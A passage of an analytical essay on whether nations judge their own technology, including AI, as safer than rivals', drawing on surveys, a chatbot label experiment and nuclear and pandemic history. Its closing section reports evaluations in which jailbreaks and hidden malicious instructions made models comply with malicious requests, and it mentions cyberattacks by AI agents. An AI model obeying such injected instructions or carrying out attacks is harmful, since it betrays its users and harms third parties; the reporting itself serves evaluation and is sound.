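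In *Value-Guided Attributions* (1989), Gerald Sande, George Goethals and colleagues had students explain the motives behind identical acts by the United States and the Soviet Union. American students tended to explain a good deed by good intentions if the United States had done it, and by self-interest if the Soviet Union had. This is the attribution error that Kahneman and Renshon described, applied to whole countries.

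### Seeing the dispute from the other side

The Cold War experiments mostly tested Americans, so they couldn't show whether the other side had the same habit. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek report a survey experiment in China and the United States. They looked for what they call security dilemma thinking, in which people know their own country acts defensively but don't see how threatening it looks to the other side.

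Both American and Chinese respondents showed evidence of judging the same conduct differently depending on which country did it, and the difference was especially pronounced among the Chinese respondents. That could mean that Chinese people are more biased, but it could also reflect geography. American warships regularly patrol near China, while Chinese warships rarely come near California, so a Chinese respondent has more reason to see the other side's forces as a threat.

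Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found that the obvious remedy, having people imagine how the dispute looks to the other side, changes which policies people prefer, but often towards escalation.

The effect of imagining a rival's point of view seems to depend on what people already believe about the rival. Suppose an American official will hold back on AI if she thinks China is at least 50% likely to do the same, and her initial estimate is 60%. She then considers how American chip controls look from Beijing and realises that Chinese officials are probably frightened. Because frightened governments tend to arm themselves, she lowers her estimate to 40% and decides to race. This leaves both countries worse off, even though she now understands China better. Another official might conclude from the same exercise that China is arming out of fear and would respond to reassurance.

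*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reuses data from survey experiments in the two countries and reports that perspective-taking reduced people's preference for escalation, so the direction of the average effect is somewhat uncertain. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a review of behavioural research for American security officials, also treats perspective-taking as a remedy with risks. One danger is that an American who tries to think like a Chinese official will only imagine how an American would think in that official's position.

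Other remedies have done no better. *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* tested four reminders that ought to make a rival look less threatening: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, the two countries' trade, their nuclear weapons, and the fact that the other side faces the same dilemma. None easily reduced the threat that Americans and Chinese people saw in each other.

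*War or Peace?* (2017) used a game played for real money, in which both players do best if neither attacks, but each can pay a small amount to strike first and disarm the other. Chinese and Japanese students struck first more often against each other and against Americans than against their compatriots. In a second study, 127 American adults watched real CNN interviews about trade with China. Those who saw experts describe that trade favourably made fewer strikes against Chinese players, but not against Japanese players.

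Information about trade reduced attacks in the game, but a reminder about trade did little to reduce perceived threat in the survey. Perhaps a television interview is more persuasive than a sentence in a questionnaire, or a result from 127 people was partly due to chance. Players in the game attacked mainly because they were afraid of being attacked, which fits the security dilemma better than a simple dislike of foreigners.

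### One chatbot with two nationalities

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, applied the label swap to AI. In April 2026 they recruited a sample of American adults that matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant read about a newly released chatbot, either DiscoveryAI from an American company or ZhengheAI from a Chinese one. The descriptions were otherwise the same, and both chatbots were OpenAI's GPT-4o.

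Before reading the description, participants said how far they agreed with one of two statements: that some government surveillance is necessary for national security, or that social media makes people stupid. They also completed a collective narcissism questionnaire. After reading the description, they rated their trust in the chatbot and then debated the statement with it for three rounds, with the chatbot always arguing against their original position. They then rated their agreement with the statement again.

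The study measured "human-like trust", which covered the chatbot's benevolence and integrity and so is close to benevolence trust, and "functionality trust", which is competence trust. The 403 participants in the final sample had 0.26 standard deviations less benevolence trust in the Chinese chatbot than in the American one. This means a randomly chosen person who read the American description would trust their chatbot's motives more than a randomly chosen person who read the Chinese one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Because the sample was small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.46 standard deviations.

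Trust in competence was almost the same for both labels. Participants apparently thought a Chinese company could build a chatbot as well as an American one, but were less sure that the Chinese chatbot would serve their interests.

This distrust had no visible effect on the debates. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant full agreement with the chatbot's side, participants moved from 25 to 36 on average, and the label made no significant difference to how far they moved. The study could rule out a difference larger than about 0.28 standard deviations, but not a smaller one. Participants conceded points to both chatbots about equally often. Only ten of their 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, and these were spread fairly evenly between the two labels.

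Distrust of foreign AI can still affect what people do. The participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot and had nothing to lose by listening. An official deciding whether a ministry may use a Chinese system acts on trust before hearing any arguments, and the label did affect trust.

Liu and colleagues expected collective narcissism to widen the trust gap, but it didn't. People high in the trait changed their minds less, whichever country they thought the chatbot came from. Neither chatbot insulted the United States, so the experiment wasn't a strong test of a theory about sensitivity to slights. Still, the result counts against the view that national grievance is the main reason Americans distrust Chinese AI.

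In the political debates with the "Chinese" chatbot, people who trusted its benevolence more were persuaded less, once the researchers accounted for the other kinds of trust. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who think a foreign AI is sincere may also think it sincerely serves its makers. They found this pattern after their planned analysis had failed, so it may well be due to chance.

The description of the chatbots probably contributed to the contrast between trust in competence and trust in motives. It called both systems "state-of-the-art" and presented them as examples of what their country's researchers could achieve. This gave participants a reason to think either chatbot was competent, but no information about the intentions of the company behind it, so the country label could influence trust in motives more. A fairer comparison would include favorable information about both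 competence and intentions, or about neither.

The groups were also uneven. Liu and colleagues excluded 40 people who failed to recall the chatbot's name or nationality, and the number of messages implies that 222 of those who remained were shown the Chinese label and 181 the American one. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in twenty. If people were more likely to notice and remember a Chinese label than an American one, the two groups may have differed slightly in attentiveness. I expect this matters little, but it's a reason to replicate the study.

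### Chinese users and Chinese AI

No one has published the same experiment with Chinese participants, but *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) reports a survey of 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Each participant rated ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek from 1 to 5 on "affective trust", meaning emotional comfort with the product and a sense that it was benevolent, and on "cognitive trust", which was close to competence trust.

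DeepSeek scored higher on both affective trust (3.44 against 3.18, or 0.38 standard deviations) and cognitive trust (3.58 against 3.50, or 0.13), with the larger difference in affective trust. The pattern resembles the American one with the countries reversed.

These were real products, though, so the ratings depend on more than a label. DeepSeek may have been better at conversation in Chinese. ChatGPT isn't officially available in mainland China, and people who reach it through a workaround may find it less comfortable to use. Some of the affective questions were also about the product's behaviour, such as whether it responded with empathy when a user reported a problem. The survey ran from February to April 2025, just after DeepSeek became a source of national pride.

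The most informative result concerns trust in the government's handling of AI. Huang and colleagues compared people one standard deviation below the average on this measure with people one standard deviation above it:

| Trust in the government on AI | Kind of trust | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Affective | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| High | Affective | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |
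| Low | Cognitive | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| High | Cognitive | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |

DeepSeek's advantage nearly disappeared among people who doubted their government. People seem to consider whether they trust whoever is behind a product, not just whether it comes from their own country. If Chinese users preferred DeepSeek merely because it was Chinese, the doubters should have preferred it too. However, patriotic feeling could raise both trust in the government and trust in DeepSeek, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

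Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* describes interviews with 20 AI users in Shanghai, 17 of whom strongly preferred Chinese products, rarely for technical reasons. A teacher expressed loyalty, saying that using a Chinese chatbot felt like "supporting our own team". An office worker gave a more practical reason. She said she could seek protection as a citizen if a Chinese company leaked her data, but wouldn't know whom to call if the data ended up in the United States.

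A graduate student used DeepSeek for most things because she thought ChatGPT might pass her data to the American government. But she preferred ChatGPT for complaining about her university, because she thought the Chinese government wouldn't find out. She trusted each product with the information its home government was least likely to use against her, so loyalty to one country doesn't explain her choices.

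*One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment more like the American one. Participants judged the same AI model, attributed to their own nation, a rival power or an international open-source community. Cheng concludes that people judge AI by its geopolitical identity as well as its capabilities. In a related experiment, messages presenting foreign technology as a threat significantly lowered positive feelings towards a foreign AI system.

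Cheng's summary gives no effect sizes, but the third label improves the design. With only two labels, a researcher can't tell whether people overrate their own country's AI or underrate the rival's. If people gave the same model 70 points when it was labeled as their own country's, 60 as the open-source community's and 40 as the rival's, two-thirds of the 30-point gap would come from a lower view of the rival, which "positive illusions" describes poorly.

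### What people tell pollsters

Surveys can't hold the conduct constant, but they reach many more people. In Li's parallel surveys, trust in the European Union, technology companies and research institutes fell between trust in people's own government and trust in the rival's. People who thought AI was good for society and who supported international cooperation trusted nearly everyone more, including the rival. Some of the distrust of a rival's AI may therefore be distrust of AI, or of foreigners generally.

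In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries, not including China, whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, report that a median of 55% trusted their own country, while 32% did not. For the foreign powers, the figures come from Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*:

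| Trusted to regulate AI effectively | Median of 25 countries | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 43% |
| United States | 37% | 44% |
| China | 27% | 13% |

Favouring one's own country is common but far from universal. In India, 89% trusted their own country on AI. Only 22% of Greeks trusted theirs, while around 40% trusted the EU. Americans were almost evenly divided about the United States, with 44% trusting it and 47% not, and they trusted the EU about as much.

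These figures give a rough third-country comparison. Americans trusted the United States more than China by 31 percentage points, while across all 25 countries median trust in the United States exceeded median trust in China by only 10. Most of the 21-point difference comes from Americans' lower trust in China, which accounts for 14 points, while their higher trust in the United States accounts for 7.

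This doesn't show that 10 points is the correct gap. Many of the 25 countries are American allies, and most of their citizens have probably never read a Chinese or an American AI law. In Japan, which has its own disputes with China, only 7% of people trusted China, an even smaller share than in the United States. But more people trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia.

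Many respondents probably knew little about AI regulation and answered from their general opinion of each country. In Turkey, 57% of those who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who disliked it. For China, the figures were 55% and 21%.

Trust also varies by party within a country. When Donald Trump, a Republican, was president, 54% of Republicans and Republican-leaning Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning Americans. Supporters of the governing party were also more trusting in most of the other countries. Like the Chinese users who doubted their government, these people seem to be judging whoever is in charge. If so, a change of government could alter how safe people think their own country's AI is, even if the same engineers were building it.

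### Motives more than ability

Americans distrust China on AI even though many of them think it is ahead. In the 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited in the opening section, three times as many Americans put China ahead as put the United States ahead, while 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% weren't sure. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to put the United States ahead, but only 17% of Republicans did.

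A poll of more than 18,000 people by the consultancy Public First found the same split between admiration and trust. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability and innovation. But people trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese and then American ones. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* puts net trust at +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China.

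Together with the chatbot experiment and the Chinese survey, this suggests that favouritism affects judgments of motives more than judgments of ability. That makes sense, because people can't test a foreign government's intentions the way they can test a chatbot. Patriotic people who underrate a Chinese chatbot will soon run into evidence that it works, since anyone can try it.

However, polls on ability disagree. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that just over half of the Americans in the Public First poll still saw the United States as ahead, compared with 12% in Pew's poll. Pew let people answer that they weren't sure or that the countries were equal, and about half did. If most of those people would choose the United States when pressed, both polls could be right. That would mean Americans do favour their own country on ability when they don't know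 the answer.

If favouritism is mostly about motives, it should distort people's estimates of misuse more than their estimates of losing control. In the earlier formula for the own-rival gap, (1 − *c*)(*m*ᵣ − *m*ₒ), it would change *m*ᵣ − *m*ₒ but have little effect on *c*, the chance of losing control. A bias that added 0.15 to *m*ᵣ − *m*ₒ would add 0.135 to the gap if *c* were 0.1, but only 0.075 if *c* were 0.5.

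That holds only if people distinguish the two harms. Someone who thinks "our engineers mean well" may also assume that their AI will behave well, which depends on the engineers' competence. None of these studies included questions about loss of control, so they can't show how often this happens.

### When distrust of a label is reasonable

An American could trust ZhengheAI less than DiscoveryAI without being prejudiced. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse. The participants did not know where ZhengheAI stored its data or who could see it, so the word "Chinese" was the best clue they had. A Chinese participant could reason similarly about an American company, since American law also lets the government demand data about foreigners.

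The American and Chinese respondents could both be right, given how the trust questionnaire was worded. One statement was that the chatbot probably "cares about our well-being", and a company may well care more about people in its own country than a foreign company does.

A label also has more influence in a brief description than in a detailed one. Kertzer and other colleagues found in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023) that adding context to survey experiments weakened the effects of whatever the researchers varied.

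A reasonable inference, though, should weaken as better evidence arrives, and it should not depend on whose system the evidence is about. Researchers could test whether both conditions hold.

### An experiment to separate bias from inference

The researchers would recruit people in the United States, China and several countries allied with neither. Participants would read about a real AI system, with its makers described as American, Chinese or from an open-source community. They would estimate the chance that the system was safe, then see the result of an independent inspection and estimate the chance again.

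In a hypothetical case, an American initially gives an American system an 80% chance of being safe and a Chinese one 50%. Both systems then pass an inspection that clears 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, which should multiply the odds that each is safe by nine. The odds rise from 4:1 to 36:1 for the American system, a 97% chance, and from 1:1 to 9:1 for the Chinese one, a 90% chance.

| Participant | American system, before and after | Chinese system, before and after | Gap, before and after |
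|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the evidence equally | 80% → 97% | 50% → 90% | 30 → 7 points |
| Discounts the rival's result | 80% → 97% | 50% → 60% | 30 → 37 points |

The second participant multiplies the odds by nine for the American system but by only 1.5 for the Chinese one. This is favouritism in handling evidence, and the researchers can detect it without knowing whether the first estimates were fair. Some systems should also fail the inspection, so that the researchers can see whether people make excuses for their own side.

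A participant might object that the Chinese company could have cheated. The researchers could deal with this by asking participants how reliable the inspection was before revealing which country had built the system. Anyone who first called the inspection reliable and then dismissed it after learning the country would have trouble defending the change.

Participants could treat new evidence equally and still start from unfair estimates. To check the starting estimates, the researchers could ask about systems that evaluators had already tested in private, and pay participants for accurate predictions. If Americans expected 40% of the Chinese systems to fail and only 25% did, they were too harsh, at least about the failures the tests could detect. Including participants from third countries would show whether outsiders made the same mistake.

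The questions should separate motives from ability. Participants could estimate how likely the system is to secretly pass private data to a government and, in a separate question, how likely it is to give dangerous instructions despite its safeguards. They should also say whether they mean harm to their own nation or to everybody.

Officials would be the most valuable participants, and they should do the exercise both alone and in groups. In a study of how people judge an adversary's resolve, Kertzer and other colleagues found that groups changed their beliefs less than individuals did after new information. A committee that begins by distrusting a Chinese system might therefore need much more evidence to change its mind than any of its members would alone.

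## How nations have judged their own reactors and epidemic defences

Governments have expressed confidence in the safety of their own nuclear reactors and epidemic defences, and events have since tested some of those judgments. Nobody can yet check whether an official was right to trust his own country's superintelligence. Reactors are probably the closest precedent for AI, because rival states developed a dangerous technology at the same time, and each major accident gave the other states reason to ask whether the same could happen to them.

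Officials usually pointed out how their own reactors differed from the one that had failed. Most of these differences were real, but the officials were wrong to conclude that a severe accident could not happen at home.

### Moscow after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Nobody died, and a thick concrete and steel containment building kept in almost all of the most dangerous material.

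Anatoly Aleksandrov, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told the newspaper Izvestia that such an accident could happen only in a capitalist country, "where they put profits ahead of safety." Two Harvard researchers quoted him about 15 years later in the Sakharov Foundation's *The Myths of Yablokov*. One of them had been lecturing in the Soviet Union that week. He had told his hosts that no engineer should believe the remark, and had predicted a really bad Soviet accident within a decade.

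Aleksandrov had a point, since a company can save money by neglecting safety. But production targets could also tempt Soviet managers to neglect it.

Dick Thornburgh, Pennsylvania's governor, visited the Soviet Union in autumn 1979 and described the trip the day after he got home, in *Governor Thornburgh press conference following National Governors Association trip* (1979). One official told him that the Soviet Union had solved the problem of safety. Another, who had more direct authority over energy, was less dismissive and said that because of Three Mile Island the new 1,000-megawatt reactors would have containment buildings, which the existing 440-megawatt ones lacked.

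More than six years later, Thornburgh gave a starker account in Associated Press coverage of Chernobyl that included Furlow's *Environmental Groups, Nuclear Industry Joust Over Chernobyl Disaster* (1986). In this version, the officials saw little need for containment and said that a reactor could safely stand in Red Square. The account no longer included the worried official. The 1979 account is probably more reliable, because by 1986 Thornburgh knew what had happened at Chernobyl, and the dismissive remarks would have been easier to remember.

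The worried official may have been flattering his guests, though. Soviet engineers had started building a 1,000-megawatt reactor with a containment in 1974, five years before the American accident. Chernobyl's 1,000-megawatt reactors were of a different type, the RBMK, and never got a full containment. The fourth began producing power at the end of 1983.

In February 1986, two months before Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded, the magazine Soviet Life published Rylskii's *Peace and Plenty in Pripyat*, about the town beside the plant. Ukraine's power minister, Vitalii Skliarov, put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years." Nikolai Fomin, the plant's chief engineer, said that even if the incredible happened, automatic systems would shut the reactor down within seconds.

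The explosion doesn't prove that Skliarov's figure was wrong. If he meant one meltdown per reactor every 10,000 years, a country running 40 reactors would still have a 4% chance of a meltdown in any decade. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had three major accidents. At Skliarov's rate, we would expect about 1.5 accidents in that time, with about an 18% chance of three or more.

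Fomin's claim was false. The RBMK's control rods took much longer than a few seconds to go in fully, and a design fault meant they could briefly raise the power as they entered. Soviet engineers had seen this happen in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, but nobody fixed the rods. The Soviet nuclear industry ignored this warning from its own reactor as well as the one from Pennsylvania, so contempt for capitalism can't be the whole explanation. The Harvard researchers blame secrecy, which prevented engineers from checking one another's calculations.

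Soviet Life was a magazine that the Soviet embassy in Washington published for American readers. It shows what Moscow wanted them to believe, and Skliarov may have been less certain in private.

### Washington and Tokyo after Chernobyl

When reporters asked about an accident like Chernobyl, Carl Walske, who headed an industry group called the Atomic Industrial Forum, said, "I don't think it's possible in the United States." The White House spokesman, Larry Speakes, said the same. Both men pointed to containment buildings, which all 101 licensed American power reactors had.

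Americans were right that their power stations were safer than Chernobyl, and it was fair for them to expect more harm from Soviet reactors than from their own. The RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, tended to magnify its operators' mistakes. Rudolf Schulten, a West German nuclear scientist, told Time in *Soviet Union Anatomy of a Catastrophe* that no Western country would accept its safety philosophy. American accidents also got far more public scrutiny, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia's 'Three Mile Island'?* (1980) had pointed out.

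Five American government reactors that made material for nuclear weapons had no containment. The Department of Energy said they didn't need it, because they had filters and ran at lower temperatures and pressures. Thomas Cochran, a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, replied, "That's what the Soviets were saying about their design, too." One of the five, at Hanford in Washington State, used graphite in its core, as Chernobyl did. The department shut it down for safety work in January 1987 and never restarted it.

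"It can't happen here" can mean that an accident like Chernobyl's is impossible, or that any large release of radiation is. The first claim was well supported for American reactors, but containment doesn't rule out every large release. The reactors that failed at Fukushima in 2011 had containments and followed a General Electric design that American companies also used.

The Soviet report on Chernobyl mainly blamed human error. Don Winston of the Atomic Industrial Forum told Time that it meant little for the United States, where technology and procedures were much better. But operator error had also contributed to Three Mile Island, so the Soviet explanation should have made Chernobyl more relevant to Americans.

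Japan had no RBMKs either, and its power reactors had containments. It responded to foreign accidents by tightening its safety measures in 1980 and again after Chernobyl, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. But according to the Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Vol. 2*, those measures still centred on accidents that the plants' designers had planned for, while other countries were paying more attention to worse ones. In 1992 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission judged severe accidents so unlikely that they were practically inconceivable from an engineering standpoint. It encouraged companies to prepare for them anyway, but did not require it.

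### The assumption before Fukushima

In September 1999, eleven years before Fukushima, workers at a uranium-processing plant in Tokaimura set off a nuclear chain reaction by using a bucket to pour in too much uranium. A government task force then said that Japan should abandon the myth that nuclear power was "absolutely safe," according to The Japan Times' *Drop nuclear safety myth institute precautions NSC report* (1999). But the task force blamed the accident on the workers' unsafe methods, so a manager at a power station could easily have concluded that his own, better-trained staff would never do the same.

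On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Japanese director general, wrote in the foreword to the agency's 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, that people in Japan had widely assumed such an accident was "simply unthinkable".

The agency calls this a basic assumption, a belief that people take so much for granted that they hardly know they hold it. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had studied the probability of accidents without considering floods. The authorities left some regulations out of date and avoided complex emergency drills, partly because they worried the public would think the plants were unsafe.

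*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), produced for Japan's parliament, the National Diet, concludes that the accident was "manmade" and that its direct causes were all foreseeable. TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all power. The regulator still told companies that they needn't plan for a total blackout, and then asked them to write the justification for this. TEPCO opposed new rules because they would interfere with its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

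These accounts conflict, since people can't knowingly ignore a danger they find unthinkable. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) suggests how both could be partly right. Employees believed that if they announced a new risk, regulators and local communities would demand excessive precautions and perhaps a long shutdown, so they "stopped thinking" about it. If so, self-interest helped sustain the illusion. TEPCO also admitted to "arrogance and overconfidence", but critics had called its first report self-justifying, so it had reason to sound contrite, and it may have found arrogance easier to admit than concealment.

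The inquiry into the Fukushima accident found signs of national pride too. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote that the nuclear elite lost interest in anything "not invented here" as Japan's self-confidence soared. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States ordered its nuclear plants to prepare to keep reactors cool even if a fire or explosion destroyed much of the site. Japan's regulator didn't pass these measures on to TEPCO, the plant's operator. The inquiry thought they might have prevented the accident. The United States was Japan's closest ally, so a country can neglect another's lessons without seeing it as a rival.

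Kurokawa called Fukushima a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as obedience and insularity. His self-criticism was brave, but it gave foreigners an excuse to think the accident had nothing to do with them. Amano warned that some of its causes were "not unique to Japan."

### The country ranked first for epidemics

In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. In February 2020, Donald Trump held up the ranking at a White House briefing on the new coronavirus. By the end of that year, the United States had recorded about 350,000 deaths from Covid-19, more than any other country.

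The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, not the American government, developed this ranking with the Economist Intelligence Unit and an international panel of experts. The first two organisations are American and the third is British, so some home bias is possible. But they scored every country on the same 140 questions, put the United States near the bottom for access to health care, and warned that no country was fully prepared. If the ranking was wrong, much of the error came from experts, and Trump then found it useful. Laboratories and written plans are easier to score than a government's willingness to use them.

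In 2020 Aitken and colleagues found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index had more reported Covid-19 cases and deaths per person, and Haider and colleagues found that the scores didn't predict mortality. However, Covid-19 killed mostly old people, and the rich countries that tend to score higher have older populations and count deaths more completely.

These two differences can reverse a comparison. Suppose a virus kills 5% of the people over 65 whom it infects and 0.1% of everyone else. One country is older and well prepared, and the other is younger, unprepared and records only half its deaths:

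| | Older, prepared country | Younger, unprepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people over 65 | 20% | 4% |
| Share of people infected | 5% | 10% |
| Deaths per million people | 540 | 296 |
| Recorded deaths per million | 540 | 148 |
| Deaths per million if 10% had caught it | 1,080 | 296 |
| Actual deaths as a share of that figure | 50% | 100% |

The prepared country halved its infections, but its recorded death rate is more than three times as high. In the last row, which corrects for age and missing records, the prepared country did better.

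Ledesma and colleagues made a similar correction in 2023, using estimates of excess deaths during the pandemic. They found that countries with higher index scores had lower mortality for their age structure, even after accounting for income. But the result didn't hold with estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist. Several of the researchers had also worked on the index. A 2022 Lancet study of 177 countries, which also adjusted for age, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. It did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another.

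The index may therefore have been a reasonable guide to countries in general, though the evidence is mixed. It was a poor guide to the United States, which lost more people relative to its population than most other rich countries.

It's also hard to know how much of the American government's confidence was real. In January 2020 Trump said that he had the virus "totally under control", but in March he told the journalist Bob Woodward, "I wanted to always play it down." *Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2022) quotes both remarks and contrasts Trump and other confident leaders, including Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil and Narendra Modi in India, with the leaders of Taiwan and New Zealand, who gave early warnings and followed expert advice. The comparison is suggestive, but Moore and Bazerman chose the leaders after the results were known, and Taiwan and New Zealand are islands, which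 makes it easier to keep a virus out.

Early in 2020, some Western commentators made a claim similar to Aleksandrov's when they called the outbreak "China's Chernobyl" and blamed authoritarian secrecy. They were partly right, since police in Wuhan had reprimanded a doctor for warning his colleagues. But China's secrecy gave London and New York no reason to expect a milder epidemic. That September, Xi Jinping said China's success against the virus showed the superiority of its political system. China ended its strict controls in December 2022, when many of its oldest citizens were insufficiently vaccinated, and one study estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in the following two months.

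### Better here than elsewhere

Ordinary people also tend to think environmental conditions are better at home. Robert Gifford and colleagues (2009) asked 3,232 people in 18 countries to rate the environment in their local area, their country and the world. In 15 of the countries, people thought current conditions were better nearby than further away.

Some of these people may have been right, since environmental conditions vary widely. People's ratings of their own countries also closely matched an expert ranking, so they weren't simply expressing loyalty. Their optimism had limits, since people in nearly every country expected conditions to get worse, including in their own area.

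Opinions about the pandemic show a similar mixture of realism and favouritism. In a Pew survey of 14 countries in the summer of 2020, a median of 73% said their own country had handled the coronavirus well. Only 47% of Americans and 46% of Britons said so, which suggests that heavy losses had affected their judgment. But Americans still rated their country's response much more favourably than foreigners did. Across the other 13 countries, a median of 15% thought the United States had done well.

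### When a foreign accident does bring reform

Richard Cook and David Woods, who study safety in complex systems, call the habit of dismissing other people's accidents "distancing through differencing". They described a factory whose staff discounted a chemical fire at one of their company's plants abroad and then had a similar fire themselves. People can nearly always find a difference between themselves and whoever had the accident, so they should ask whether that difference would have prevented it.

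Suppose an official thinks there is a 90% chance that his country's reactors each melt down once in 10,000 years on average, and a 10% chance that the true rate is once in 1,000. A neighbouring country then has at least one meltdown within 500 reactor-years of operation. If he thinks the neighbour's reactors have the same meltdown rate as his own, he should raise the 10% to 47%. If he thinks the two countries' rates are unrelated, he should leave it at 10%. If he thinks the rates are equally likely to be the same or unrelated, he should raise it to about 29%.

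An official who calls foreign reactors irrelevant isn't necessarily biased, but he shouldn't also cite their years of safe operation as evidence that nuclear power is safe.

Whether a foreign accident led to reform seems to have depended a good deal on how closely the reactor or country involved resembled a nation's own. Sweden had water-cooled reactors broadly like the one at Three Mile Island, and after that accident it fitted its plants with filters to limit any radioactive release from a damaged reactor. Angela Merkel extended the lives of Germany's reactors in 2010 but closed eight of them the next year, after Fukushima. She said she had changed her mind because even a country as technologically advanced as Japan had failed to control the risks. She also had political motives, since she faced strong public opposition to nuclear power and an important state election.

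The IAEA reports that after Fukushima, governments in many other countries ran "stress tests" to see how their plants would cope with extreme natural hazards, and installed backup supplies of power and water. The American industry's safety body, INPO (2012), wrote that plants also had to prepare for the unexpected, including events more severe than their designers had assumed. This was a considerable change from Walske's answer in 1986. Americans could hardly dismiss a General Electric design as foreign technology. Their regulator could also order improvements, whereas Japan's had lacked authority over the companies and belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

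Contact between engineers probably also helps. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged information about reactor safety during the Cold War, but stopped after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. They resumed discussions after a summit in 1985, according to *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Even uninterrupted exchanges might not have prevented the Chernobyl accident, since the Soviet industry did so little about the fault at Ignalina.

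Countries often learn most from harm they have suffered themselves. Taiwan built a national epidemic command centre after SARS reached it in 2003, and South Korea improved its testing after an outbreak of MERS in 2015. Fred Bernthal of the American nuclear regulator visited the Soviet Union after Chernobyl and found its experts reassessing nuclear safety as Americans had after Three Mile Island. "We were chastened by TMI," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Seen Reassessing Nuclear Safety*. But a country may not learn even from an accident at home if the people running its other plants can blame it on somebody else, as happened after Tokaimura.

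AI developers in the United States and China build their systems in broadly similar ways, so they have less excuse than reactor engineers had for ignoring each other's accidents. A Chinese laboratory might be right to blame the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents on American haste, but it would still need to check whether its own training methods could produce agents that behave the same way.

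## Is either country's AI measurably safer?

Anyone could check one difference between American and Soviet reactors, the containment building. AI has no safety feature that visible, but evaluators can put American and Chinese models through the same tests. By late 2026, American models were clearly better at refusing to help criminals, and Chinese models were more politically censored. The tests provided very little evidence about which country is less likely to lose control of its AI.

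### Help for criminals

The best-known figures date from September 2025, when CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5. When the researchers used jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model ignore its safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests and the American models with 8%, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. The researchers also hid malicious instructions in material that the models handled while working as agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). One DeepSeek model was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow those instructions.

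CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called reliance on DeepSeek's models "dangerous and shortsighted". A national body that grades a rival country's models may be biased in favor of its own country's, and it also chooses which weaknesses to look for. Before testing the abilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks so that it couldn't pick the ones on which the Chinese model did worst. In any case, the gap between 94% and 8% is too large for a slightly unfair method to explain.

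Later tests had similar results. In 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did and would help develop cyberattacks. But it seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese models CAISI had tested. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a French non-profit with no obvious national stake, also found GLM-5.2 much further behind on safety than on ability. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated Chinese think tank found that most of the coding models it tested had too few safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

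The American advantage is smaller against a persistent criminal. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, a criminal who tried ten times would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tried thirty times would have a 92% chance. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and a company can ban a suspicious user.

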